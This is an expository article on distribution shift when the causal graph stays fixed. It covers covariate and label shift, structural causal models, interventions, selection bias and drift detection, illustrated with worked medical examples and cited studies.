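# Distribution shift when the causal graph stays fixed

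## Causal graphs, mechanisms and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a statistical or machine-learning model learns from and the data people later use it on. Most theory of prediction rules this out by assuming that every example, in training and in use, comes independently from one fixed probability distribution. Under that assumption, some learning methods provably approach the lowest achievable error as data accumulate. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) write in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that "all bets are off" when the assumption fails.

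A distribution shift often leaves the underlying causes unchanged. For example, a cold winter brings in more patients with the same disease, or a hospital starts giving an old drug to new kinds of patients. Researchers describe such cases with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes. They then ask which parts of a model still hold when the data distribution changes but the arrows do not.

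### A pneumonia model in August and January

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a hypothetical example. In August a team trains a model to predict from a chest X-ray whether a physician will diagnose pneumonia. In the training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%, and since nobody has altered the model, the incoming X-rays must be different.

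The natural reading is that far more people now have pneumonia, while the disease shows up on film just as it did in August. If that is right, the true rate in January is probably higher than 5%, because the model learned in a season when pneumonia was rare and so tends to read a doubtful image as healthy. Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the model flags 60% of patients who have pneumonia and 0.04% of those who do not. In August that comes to about 0.1% of all patients. If sick and healthy lungs look the same in January, both rates still hold, and the true share π of patients with pneumonia has to satisfy

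0.6π + 0.0004(1 − π) = 0.05

which gives π ≈ 8.3%.

Lipton and colleagues turn this reasoning into a method for any number of diagnoses. It needs a model whose pattern of right and wrong answers distinguishes the diagnoses, but no labelled data from January. It also assumes that the disease looks the same on film, which the unlabelled January X-rays cannot prove.

### Shifts defined by which probabilities change

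Write X for the model's inputs and Y for its target, the variable it has to predict. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Under the standard definitions, covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common sources. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, and the January case is most naturally read as label shift. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, the hospital might adopt a stricter criterion for diagnosing pneumonia, so that the same image gets a different label.

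Terms for the types of shift vary. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. Definitions of concept drift vary too. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, also requires P(X) to stay fixed, a condition that many authors omit.

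Shifts can also combine or fall outside these categories. Tasche analyses a class of shifts that amount to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. He also points out that when data from the new setting are unlabelled, nobody can meaningfully predict the labels without assuming some restriction on how the distribution may have changed.

The choice between assuming covariate shift and label shift matters because a label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. Lipton and colleagues consider a model whose only input is whether the patient has a cough. Suppose (invented figures again) that 90% of people with pneumonia cough, and 10% of everyone else. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, the probability that a coughing patient has it is about 0.9%, by Bayes' rule. When 8.3% have it, the probability is about 45%. The probability that the model estimates has risen fiftyfold, even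 though the disease causes coughs at the same rate as before. An analyst who assumed that the January data reflected a covariate shift would keep the August value of P(Y|X) and miss most of the epidemic.

An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a year or a region. Many papers use "domain" instead. The clinic in August and the same clinic in January count as two environments.

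### Causal graphs and structural causal models

On the ward, the severity of a patient's pneumonia (S) affects whether doctors prescribe a certain drug (D), and both severity and the drug affect whether the patient recovers (R). The causal graph has three arrows: S → D, S → R and D → R. A variable's direct causes, or parents, are the variables with an arrow into it. In this graph, S has no parents, D has one (S) and R has two (S and D).

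A structural causal model adds one equation and one noise term for each variable. For a graph of this shape, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write the equations as follows, with the letters changed here to fit the ward:

S := f₁(U₁)

D := f₂(S, U₂)

R := f₃(S, D, U₃)

The noise terms U stand for whatever the graph leaves out, such as a doctor's habits or a patient's immune system. In the second equation, for example, let U₂ be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and suppose the doctor prescribes the drug to a severe case when U₂ is below 0.9 and to a mild case when it is below 0.2. Then 90% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones get the drug. The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side produces the left. The equation can't be solved backwards for S, because giving a patient the drug does not change how ill that patient was on arrival.

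A variable's equation and noise together determine its conditional distribution given its direct causes, P(variable | its direct causes). This distribution is the variable's mechanism. Severity has no causes in the graph, so its mechanism is P(S).

The model usually assumes that the arrows form no loops and that the noise terms are independent of one another. The second assumption fails when something unmeasured affects two variables. If a patient's income influenced both the prescription and the recovery, and nobody recorded it, then P(R|S, D) estimated from hospital records would mix the effect of the drug with the effect of income.

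### One joint distribution, several factorisations

Under these assumptions the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms, one per variable:

P(S, D, R) = P(S) P(D|S) P(R|S, D)

This is the causal factorisation. Probability theory allows other orders just as well, for instance

P(S, D, R) = P(R) P(D|R) P(S|D, R)

which starts from recovery and works back to severity. Both products assign the same probability to every kind of patient. For a graph like this one, in which an arrow joins every pair of variables, no quantity of passively collected data from a single environment would favour either.

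They behave differently when something changes. Suppose that 20% of patients are severe cases and that doctors prescribe as above. Among severe cases, 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among mild cases, 95% recover with the drug and 90% without it. Then a bad winter raises the share of severe cases to 50%, while prescribing and the response to the drug stay the same. The table shows one entry from each factor before and after this change.

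| Probability | 20% severe | 50% severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal factorisation** | | |
| Severe | 20% | 50% |
| Gets the drug, given severe | 90% | 90% |
| Recovers, given severe and on the drug | 60% | 60% |
| **Non-causal factorisation** | | |
| Recovers | 84% | 75% |
| Got the drug, given recovery | 31% | 49% |
| Was severe, given drug and recovery | 42% | 74% |

Only the first factor changed in the causal factorisation, while all three changed in the other because a quantity such as P(S|D, R) does not correspond to a single process on the ward. It combines, through Bayes' rule, the severity of admissions, the prescribing habits and the response to the drug, so a change in any of these can alter it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) calls such factorisations "entangled".

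Their example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude may be nearly the same in both, since the same physics produces it. No such process produces the distribution of altitude at a given temperature, which depends on where each country's stations are. The arithmetic shows that we have no reason to expect the parts of a non-causal factorisation to be stable, even if nearly every mechanism is. It does not show that mechanisms stay the same from one place to the next, which is a separate claim about the world.

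### Hard and soft interventions

An intervention is an outside change to a mechanism. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. If the hospital gives every patient the drug, the second equation becomes D := 1. Severity then no longer affects who gets the drug, so the arrow S → D disappears. The intervention is usually written do(D := 1), a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

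Forcing a value is different from observing it. Before the order, with 20% of cases severe, 76% of patients on the drug recover, against 88% of those not on it. The drug looks harmful, although it helps mild and severe cases alike, because doctors give it mostly to the very ill. After the order 88% of all patients recover; had the hospital withdrawn the drug from everybody, 80% would. Two sums over the levels of severity s give the figures for observing and for forcing:

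P(R | D = 1) = Σ P(s | D = 1) P(R | s, D = 1) = 76%

P(R | do(D := 1)) = Σ P(s) P(R | s, D = 1) = 88%

Both sums use the same recovery mechanism and differ only in their weights. Severe cases make up 53% of the patients whose doctors chose the drug, but 20% of patients overall.

A soft intervention keeps the arrows into a variable but changes how the variable responds to its causes. Suppose the hospital relaxes its guidelines, and doctors now prescribe the drug to 60% of mild cases instead of 20%, and still to 90% of severe ones. P(D|S) has changed, but severity still influences the prescription, so the graph is the same. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical example in which X₂ := 2X₁ + N₂, where N₂ is noise, is replaced with X₂ := X₁³ + N₂. X₁ is still the only direct cause of X₂. Changing the distribution of the noise would also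 count as a soft intervention.

Under the relaxed guidelines, recovery among patients on the drug rises from 76% to 85% because more of them have mild cases, although the drug works no better than before.

### What the definitions leave open

Under the statistical definitions, this last change is a change in P(Y|X), where X is the drug and Y is recovery. Two quite different events would produce the same 85%. Severe cases might have fallen from 20% to 8% of admissions while the old guidelines were still in force. Or, among severe cases who take the drug, a better version of it might have raised recovery from 60% to 77%. A hospital would want to know the cause before changing its treatment or retraining its model.

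A change in P(X) can also have more than one cause. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a model that outlines brain tumours, developed on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients and then used in clinics with weaker scanners. The images differ partly because of the scanners and partly because of the patients, and older and younger people also get different tumours. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that corrections that work for a change in how clinics acquire images fail when the frequency of disease has changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, observe that alarms from software that monitors models in use indicate that something changed but not why.

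Better measurement does not remove the difficulty. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) defines the sizes of shifts in X and in Y|X more rigorously than earlier theory did, using optimal transport, the most efficient way to move one distribution onto the other, but it still measures distributions. Users of a model also usually cannot check the assumption that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, because they would need labelled data from the new environment, which they lack. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) describes covariate shift as an untestable assumption that carries implicit causal assumptions.

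Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) observe in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the direction of the arrow between X and Y determines which conditional distribution is a mechanism: P(Y|X) when the inputs cause the target, and P(X|Y) when the target causes the inputs. Pneumonia causes the shadow on the X-ray, so it was reasonable to assume that P(X|Y) stayed the same from August to January, but unreasonable to assume this of P(Y|X). The definitions of covariate shift and label shift don't supply this causal direction, because they specify which distribution changed but not what changed it.

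## Where a shift can enter while the graph stays fixed

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but not how strong the effects are or how common each value is, so one graph can fit very different data. People who call a causal system fixed usually mean that more than the arrows has stayed the same, but they may mean either of two things.

In the strict sense, only the distributions of root variables, those with no causes in the graph, change. Every other variable responds to its causes as before. The bad winter on the ward was such a shift, because it brought in more severe cases and changed nothing else. In the wide sense, only the target has to respond to its direct causes as before. Doctors can change how they prescribe, and the hospital can buy new scanners, as long as a patient of given severity on a given treatment has the same chance of recovery.

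A system that is fixed in the strict sense is normally fixed in the wide sense too. The exception is when the target is itself a root, such as a disease in a graph of only the disease and a test for it. If the disease becomes more common, the system is still fixed in the strict sense, because only a root has changed. It is no longer fixed in the wide sense, because the mechanism of a target without causes is simply P(Y), which has changed.

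Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify shifts by the part of the structural causal model that changes. They use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, and they distinguish five kinds:

- Exogenous drift is a change in the distribution of a root variable.
- Confounder drift is a change in a variable that affects both the target and another of the model's inputs.
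- Endogenous drift is a change in how some variable responds to its direct causes.
- Target drift is endogenous drift at the target itself.
- Structural drift adds or removes arrows, so the graph no longer stays fixed.

Barboza and colleagues then match these kinds to the older statistical categories, pairing exogenous drift with covariate shift and the other four with a change in P(Y|X). The pairing is a reasonable first guess, but it fails in simple cases because the effect of a shift on P(Y|X) depends on which variables X contains. In their simulations, exogenous drift also moved their measure of change in P(Y|X).

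### More severe cases, with no change in treatment

Barboza and colleagues explain confounder drift with severity, treatment and recovery, the same three variables as on the ward. In a new example with invented figures, doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Among treated patients, 50% of severe cases and 90% of mild cases recover. Among untreated patients, 30% of severe cases and 80% of mild cases recover.

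Suppose 20% of patients are severe cases. Of every 1,000 patients, doctors treat 160 severe cases and 160 mild ones. 80 of the severe cases and 144 of the mild ones recover, so recovery among the treated is 224 out of 320, or 70%. If the severe share rises to 60%, doctors treat 480 severe cases and 80 mild ones, and 240 of the severe cases and 72 of the mild ones recover. Recovery among the treated is then 312 out of 560, or about 56%.

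The distribution of severity is the only mechanism on the ward that changed. Severe cases used to make up half of the treated group and now make up six-sevenths.

The drug adds 20 points to recovery in severe cases and 10 in mild ones, and severe cases are now more common, so its average benefit has risen from 12 points to 16. But as in the earlier example, treated patients do worse than untreated ones because more of them are severe cases. This gap widens from 7 points to almost 11, which makes the drug look more harmful than before. As Barboza and colleagues remark, the average effect of a treatment can change under confounder drift even though its effect at each level of the confounder stays the same.

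The shift is a covariate shift for a model that takes both severity and treatment as inputs. The recovery rate for each of the four combinations of severity and treatment has not changed, only how often each combination occurs. P(Y|X) has changed, however, if the model's only input is treatment.

This event fits two categories in Barboza and colleagues' table. Severity is a root of the graph, so the event is exogenous drift, which they pair with covariate shift. Severity also affects treatment and recovery, so the event is also confounder drift, which they pair with a change in P(Y|X). Each pairing is correct for one of the two models.

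### A new guideline and a drug that works less well

Two further changes help to separate the wide sense of "fixed" from a change in the target's mechanism. In both cases, the severe share is back at 20% and the graph keeps the same arrows. In the first, a new guideline cuts the rate at which doctors treat severe cases from 80% to 40%. In the second, severe cases develop resistance to the drug, and recovery among those who take it falls from 50% to 40%.

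The table gives the probability of recovery that would be correct for three models, which differ only in what they see.

| Change on the ward | Model sees severity: severe case | Model sees treatment: treated patient | Model sees both: treated severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 70% | 50% |
| Severe share rises from 20% to 60% | 46% | 56% | 50% |
| Doctors treat 40% of severe cases, down from 80% | 38% | 77% | 50% |
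| Drug works less well in severe cases | 38% | 65% | 40% |

The guideline affects both models that use a single variable, even though recovery still depends on severity and treatment in the same way. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that endogenous drift elsewhere in the graph doesn't change the distribution of the target given all its direct causes, but may change its distribution given a variable further upstream.

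The severity column describes a common practical problem. A hospital that scores patients on arrival can't use treatment in the score, because nobody has chosen a treatment yet. Without treatment, the data are identical under the guideline and the resistance. In both cases, the severe share stays at 20%, recovery among severe cases falls to 38%, and recovery among mild cases stays at 82%. An analyst with only records of severity and recovery couldn't tell which of the two had happened, even though only the resistance altered the target's mechanism.

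When the target's own mechanism changes, recording more of the existing causes does not restore the old prediction. P(X) can also change if some of the inputs are effects of the target, but if none are, it stays the same and software that monitors only the inputs will not detect the shift.

Castro and colleagues describe a version that comes from the people who label the data. Health centres in an international project may use slightly different grading scales, so the same scan gets different labels. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and suggest that a project may have to recalibrate its labels or redo some of them. *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) gives a related theoretical result about excess risk, the error a model makes beyond that of the best possible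 predictor. When the inputs cause the target, m labelled examples from the old environment reduce excess risk in the new one at a rate of about 1/m, but only if P(Y|X) is the same in both.

Some authors call the graph fixed in cases that satisfy neither the strict nor the wide sense. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study models that read text from several sources, such as the clinical notes of two hospitals. In their basic graph, the source affects both the text and the label. They define "provenance shift" as a change in P(label | source) while the graph remains the same. The source is the label's only direct cause in that graph, so this shift changes the target's mechanism.

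### Which inputs keep P(Y|X) the same

We can represent the environment by adding a node E to the graph, with an arrow from E to each variable whose distribution or mechanism has changed. P(Y|X) is the same in both environments if the inputs X block every path between E and Y. This general rule accounts for the table.

An input can block a path or open it, depending on the directions of the arrows. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, using B as an input blocks the path, because A then carries no further information about C. In A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless B or something it affects is an input. Such an input opens the path because two unrelated causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. If a lawn is wet and it has not rained, for example, somebody probably ran the sprinkler.

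Under the new guideline, E points to treatment. If a model's only input is treatment, conditioning on it blocks the path E → treatment → recovery. But it also opens the path E → treatment ← severity → recovery, because the arrows from E and severity meet at treatment. A patient on the drug is now less likely to be a severe case than before the guideline. Adding severity as an input closes the second path.

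Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, apply such a rule to heart disease. A high body mass index can thicken the heart's main pumping chamber, and it also affects the electrocardiogram (ECG) that a model might use to diagnose the condition. If the model uses only the ECG and is then applied to a heavier population, P(Y|X) will in general have changed, but it stays the same if the model also uses body mass index. Blaas and colleagues list many published ECG models that leave out age, sex and body mass index even where these were available.

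They also ran simulations in which patients belonged to one of two groups. In one, a higher signal indicated disease in the first group and health in the second, and 40% of the training population belonged to the second group. A classifier that used only the signal did worse than random guessing once the second group made up more than 80% of the test population. A classifier that also used the group matched the best possible accuracy for those inputs. In another simulation, the disease had a much stronger effect on the signal than the group had on the disease, so leaving out the group made almost no difference. A modeller can use the rule to determine whether P(Y|X) can change, but the size of the loss depends on the strength of these effects and the size of the shift.

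Adding inputs does not always help, either. Suppose the characteristic does not cause the disease but shares an unmeasured cause with it. If the shift acts on the characteristic, conditioning on the characteristic opens a path from E through the unmeasured cause to the disease. Leaving the characteristic out does not solve the problem, because the signal is an effect of it, and conditioning on the signal opens the same path. Blaas and colleagues find that neither choice is stable in general in this setting.

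Effects of the target can be safe inputs alongside its causes. *Semi-Generative Modelling* considers a disease Y with risk factors C, such as smoking, and symptoms F. If risk factors affect symptoms only through the disease, then

P(Y|C, F) = P(Y|C) P(F|Y) / Σ P(y|C) P(F|y)

where the sum runs over the possible values y of the disease. The distribution of the risk factors, P(C), appears nowhere on the right. A region with more smokers therefore has a different P(X) and the same P(Y|X). As *Semi-Generative Modelling* notes, this stops being true if the environment also acts directly on the symptoms. If people in one region take more cough medicine, for instance, a missing cough is weaker evidence that they are healthy.

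### Predicting causes from effects

Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish causal prediction, where the inputs are causes of the target, from anticausal prediction, where the inputs are its effects. Predicting recovery from severity and treatment is causal. Their example of anticausal prediction is a program that reads handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the movement that produces the image, so the program infers a cause from its effect. They note that anticausal prediction may seem unnatural but is ubiquitous in machine learning.

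Medical tests have the same structure. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and gives a negative result for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). At a prevalence of 10%, 9% of the population are sick and test positive, and another 9% are healthy and test positive, so a positive result is right half the time. At a prevalence of 50%, the figures are 45% and 5%, and a positive result is right 90% of the time. This proportion, the test's positive predictive value, is one entry of P(Y|X), and it rose from 50% to 90% even though sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

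The disease is the only root in this graph, so its increase is exogenous drift in Barboza and colleagues' scheme. It is also target drift, because the disease is the target. They pair exogenous drift with covariate shift, which is wrong here because the shift is a label shift. Tan and colleagues, in a table comparing types of shift, wrongly list P(Y|X) as unchanged under label shift. P(X) has changed as well, since positive results rise from 18% of the population to 50%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that definitions of the main types of shift leave some distributions unspecified, and that the literature often does not cover what happens to them.

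Label shift is comparatively easy to correct if the new prevalence is known. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling the mechanism, P(X|Y), and then computing P(Y|X) by Bayes' rule with the new P(Y). For the test, the odds of disease before testing rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine. Multiplying the old odds after a positive result, 1:1, by nine gives 9:1, or a 90% probability of disease. This correction requires no new test results from patients whose disease status is known.

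The correction fails if the test has changed. Suppose a new scanner makes healthy tissue look suspicious twice as often, so that specificity falls from 90% to 80%, while prevalence stays at 10%. Of the whole population, 9% are now sick and test positive and 18% are healthy and test positive, so only a third of positive results are correct. This isn't label shift, because P(Y) has stayed the same and P(X|Y) has changed. It isn't covariate shift either, because P(Y|X) has changed. The disease still arises in the same way, so the system is still fixed in the wide sense.

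*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* classifies scanner differences as covariate shift, whereas Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category, acquisition shift. They add the patient's true anatomy to the graph as an unobserved variable and treat the image as an imperfect measurement of it. A new scanner changes how the anatomy is measured, while a different mix of patients changes the distribution of anatomy. They also distinguish manifestation shift, in which the disease affects the anatomy differently.

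Whether a difference between scanners or cameras can count as covariate shift depends on where the labels come from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not have changed, so predicting it from a photograph of a skin lesion is anticausal. A doctor's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" based on the same photograph might well have changed, so predicting the verdict is causal. If doctors would judge any given image the same way whichever camera took it, a new camera causes a covariate shift for the model that predicts their verdicts, but usually not for the one that predicts biopsy results.

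The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the inputs cause the target. Its example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. This fits the assumption if people label the pictures by looking at them. Often, though, the origin of the labels is unclear. Castro and colleagues describe labels taken from radiology reports, where the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

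### Refitting under covariate shift

Even when P(Y|X) is the same in both environments, a model that has learned it imperfectly may need refitting. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are common, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

The best straight-line fit to a curve depends on the distribution of the inputs, so it can change even when the curve does not. Suppose the response to a drug is exactly the square of the dose, Y = X². If the doses in the training data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares line is Y = X − 1/6. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is Y = 3X − 13/6. At a dose of 2, where the true response is 4, the first line predicts 1.83 and the second predicts 3.83.

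A common remedy is importance weighting, which gives each training example the weight P′(x)/P(x), where P′ is the distribution of inputs in the new environment. Examples typical of that environment then count for more. Estimating the weights requires only unlabelled data from the new environment. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) explains that ordinary fitting can fail under covariate shift when the class of models is not expressive enough. With sufficient data, a model that can represent the true relation does not need the weights.

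In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) tested this on the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000 others whose ages could differ from those in training. Weighting partly made up for the age difference in a simple linear model. It reduced the accuracy of a more flexible model, which combines many decision trees, because weighting makes estimates noisier and this model had little misfit to correct. The flexible model beat the linear one with or without an age shift. Some researchers remove the statistical effect of age from the inputs, hoping to make models robust, but this made predictions worse in every configuration.

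Weighting also requires some training data from every part of the new population. If a heart failure study recruited only men, no weighting of its data can make the sample represent a population that includes women.

### Who enters the data

Selection can make a dataset differ from the population it came from even if every mechanism is fixed in both senses. Castro and colleagues distinguish selection, which changes how people gather data, from the other shifts, which change how the data arise. Selection can affect P(Y|X) quite differently depending on what it is based on.

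Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates a tumour's volume from a scan. The image depends on both the volume and the dose of a contrast agent. In a simplified version without noise, suppose brightness equals volume plus dose, the dose is 0 or 2 equally often, and all volumes are equally common. A brightness of 10 then corresponds to a volume of 10 or 8, with an average of 9.

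If the researchers discard dim images, the average volume at a brightness of 10 is still 9, so selection on the inputs alone produces covariate shift. If they instead leave out patients who received the low dose, every remaining image with a brightness of 10 shows a tumour of volume 8. A model trained on these images will underestimate tumour volume in ordinary patients by 1 on average, although it may pass every test on held-out images from the same study.

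Selection on the target produces label shift. This happens when a study recruits equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers, or when engineers rebalance training data so that a rare disease appears more often. Because the engineers know what proportions they imposed, they can correct for the shift with Bayes' rule.

Selection on both inputs and target can create an association where the population has none. Suppose that coughs and broken bones are unrelated, that each affects 10% of people, and that a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Every patient without a cough then has a broken bone, compared with 10% of people without a cough in the population.

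Real selection often mixes these cases. A 2017 competition asked entrants to predict from chest scans who would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Dockès and colleagues note that the people scanned had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia, so a winning model could mistake the signs of another disease for cancer when used more widely. Another example is the set of hospital notes that Tan and colleagues discuss, where one site deliberately collects notes likely to mention substance abuse and later switches to notes from its ordinary clinical work. The proportion of positive labels at that site drops, even if its patients are no less likely to abuse substances.

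Skin-cancer datasets with biopsy results have a similar gap, since doctors refer patients for biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious. If doctors decided from the photograph alone, P(cancer | photograph) would be the same among biopsied lesions as among all lesions. If they also considered whether the patient had noticed the lesion growing, and nobody recorded the answer, a harmless-looking lesion in the dataset would be more likely to be cancer than one that looks the same in the clinic.

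## When the graph itself has changed, and how to tell

A causal graph changes when a variable gains or loses a direct cause. Barboza and colleagues call this structural drift and give the example of a tax. At first, demand for a product depends only on its price, so the graph is price → demand. Then a new policy makes the tax affect demand directly, so demand has two direct causes. Reversing an arrow also changes the graph, because one variable loses a direct cause and another gains one.

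Even this example may not involve a change to the graph. If shoppers would always have responded to such a tax, then the demand equation included the tax all along, with its value fixed at zero, and the government changed only that value. The change is then exogenous, and the graph stays the same. The graph would change if the tax had existed for years and shoppers had ignored it until a law made shops print it on the price tag, because the tax would then start to affect demand.

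*Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) distinguishes descriptive changes in the graph from physical ones. A change is descriptive if an arrow seems to be missing only because the data cover values at which the cause has little or no effect. It is physical if the effect's response to the cause has itself been switched off or on. Data from one environment cannot separate the two. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) remarks that with a single environment, anything outside the range of the data is "unempirical", so what people usually call "the" causal graph is the graph visible within that range.

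### Arrows that are cut or fall to zero

A hard intervention, such as an order to give every patient the drug, removes arrows and so changes the graph by the definition above. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) assumes that all environments share one graph but still allows hard interventions, which it counts as mechanism shifts. This is consistent if an arrow means that one variable can respond to another, even if it doesn't in every environment.

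*Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* (Bystrova and Devijver, 2026) states this convention explicitly. The reference graph contains every arrow, and an environment may alter or delete arrows but never add any. The tax fits if the later graph is the reference and the earlier years are an environment with a missing arrow. *Causal Inference amid Missingness-Specific Independencies and Mechanism Shifts* (De Aguas, Henckel and colleagues, 2025) defines soft interventions more broadly, so that a variable may gain new direct causes as long as none of them is an effect of that variable. Readers therefore can't assume that a "soft intervention" leaves the arrows unchanged.

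When an effect shrinks to zero, both the mechanism and the graph change. For example, if demand falls by b units for each unit of tax, a drop in b from 5 to 1 changes only the mechanism, while a drop to 0 also removes the arrow from tax to demand. Barboza and colleagues remove arrows in their simulations this way, by setting a coefficient to zero. No finite sample can distinguish an effect of zero from one that is small enough, and the distinction hardly matters for prediction. A drop from 5 to 1 harms prediction more than a drop from 0.01 to 0, even though only the second changes the graph.

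### Adding a node for the environment

The node E from the previous section, which represents the environment, can absorb a graph change altogether. Let E be 0 before the tax policy and 1 after it, and write

demand := f(price) if E = 0

demand := g(price, tax) if E = 1

Together these lines form one equation with price, tax and E as direct causes. The enlarged graph is correct in both periods, and the policy is a new value of a root variable. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* shows how to do something similar for thresholds. If a drug has no effect below a certain dose, we can define a context variable that records whether the dose is below that threshold, and the arrow is then missing only in that context.

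Some researchers therefore keep more than one graph. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) distinguishes the union graph from the graphs for individual contexts. De Aguas and colleagues keep a single graph and label its arrows with the contexts in which they are inactive. They study schoolchildren who take two tests, with some receiving stimulant medication in between. The first score may influence the decision to medicate, but only if the child sat the test, so they label the arrow from score to medication as absent when the score is missing.

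A graph whose environment node E has arrows to every variable would fit any set of environments, so claiming that the graph stayed fixed rules out very little unless E has no arrow to some variables. For a predictive model, the most important of these is the target.

### Leaving variables out

Bystrova and Devijver describe a treatment that affects a biomarker, which in turn affects a health outcome. Two populations differ only in how strongly the biomarker responds to treatment. An analyst with data on all three variables finds that the biomarker's mechanism differs and the outcome's does not. Without data on the biomarker, the graph shrinks to treatment → outcome, and the outcome's mechanism appears to differ. If the biomarker does not respond at all in one population, the smaller graph for that population loses its only arrow.

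Leaving out a common cause has a similar effect. In the previous section, a rise in the share of severe cases cut recovery among treated patients from 70% to 56%. If severity is missing from the data, this exogenous change makes the drug look as if it has become less effective. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic shifts, where a variable responds differently to its full set of causes, from the shifts researchers observe in data affected by hidden variables and selection. An intrinsic shift generally produces an observed one, but an observed shift can occur without an intrinsic one, as it did in the ward. A stable conditional distribution is therefore fair evidence that the mechanism behind it has not changed, but a shift in that distribution may be due to an unrecorded factor.

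Perry and colleagues speculate that a model at the level of microscopic physics would have no mechanism shifts, while a model with very few variables would have shifts everywhere because it leaves out so many causes. They expect only a few noticeable shifts in models between these extremes.

### Cows on beaches

A well-known image classifier learned to recognise cows in photographs of green pastures and may fail when the cow is on a beach. This failure can occur without a change in the causal graph, although Barboza and colleagues attribute it to a difference in the causal structure that generated the data. Suppose the animal affects the background, because people photograph cows where cows graze, and both affect the image. The beach photographs then differ in P(background | animal), which is a mechanism change with the same arrows.

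For an ordinary photograph collection, a mechanism change seems the most natural description, because the kind of animal still affects where it is photographed. Other descriptions fit data produced in other ways. If researchers paste animals onto random backgrounds, the animal no longer affects the background, so the graph loses an arrow. If the region affects both the animals and the scenery, and more photographs now come from the coast, the change is exogenous. If people assign the labels by looking at the photographs, the image causes the label and the shift is a covariate shift.

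All four descriptions agree that a given animal against a given background produces the same image as before. Whether the graph is the same depends on the list of variables, the range of their values and the convention for effects of zero. Once an analyst has settled these, whether the graph has changed is a question of fact.

### What a monitoring system would see

Barboza and colleagues simulated their five kinds of drift to find out whether each leaves a recognisable trace. They built three graphs by hand, with six to ten variables besides a target with five classes. In the third graph, the target also has effects. Each stream of data had 20,000 examples, with a drift every 2,000, and the simulator restored the original model before each new drift. They averaged over ten streams for each graph and kind of drift, with linear and with nonlinear equations, and took three measurements:

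- Marginal divergence compares the inputs in a sliding window of 200 examples with those at the start of the stream. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples.
- Conditional divergence compares the class probabilities from a logistic regression fitted to the current window with those from one fitted at the start.
- Accuracy is that of a decision tree that predicts each example before learning from it.

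| Drift | Marginal divergence | Conditional divergence | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Rises | Rises | Low to moderate |
| Confounder | Rises | Rises | Moderate |
| Endogenous | Rises | Rises | Moderate to high |
| Target | None | Rises | Moderate to high |
| Structural | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Only target drift stands out in the table. Exogenous, confounder and endogenous drift move both divergences in the same direction, and their accuracy losses overlap, so the table does not fully support Barboza and colleagues' conclusion that each kind of drift has a characteristic signature.

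In the second graph, the target has no effects and its direct causes all appear to be among the inputs, so exogenous drift cannot change the true P(Y|X). The measured conditional divergence still rose, probably because the simulator assigns each example to the class of the nearest of 50 prototypes, which produces irregular boundaries, while logistic regression draws straight ones. The best fit therefore moves when the inputs do, as it did for the straight line fitted to a curve in the previous section.

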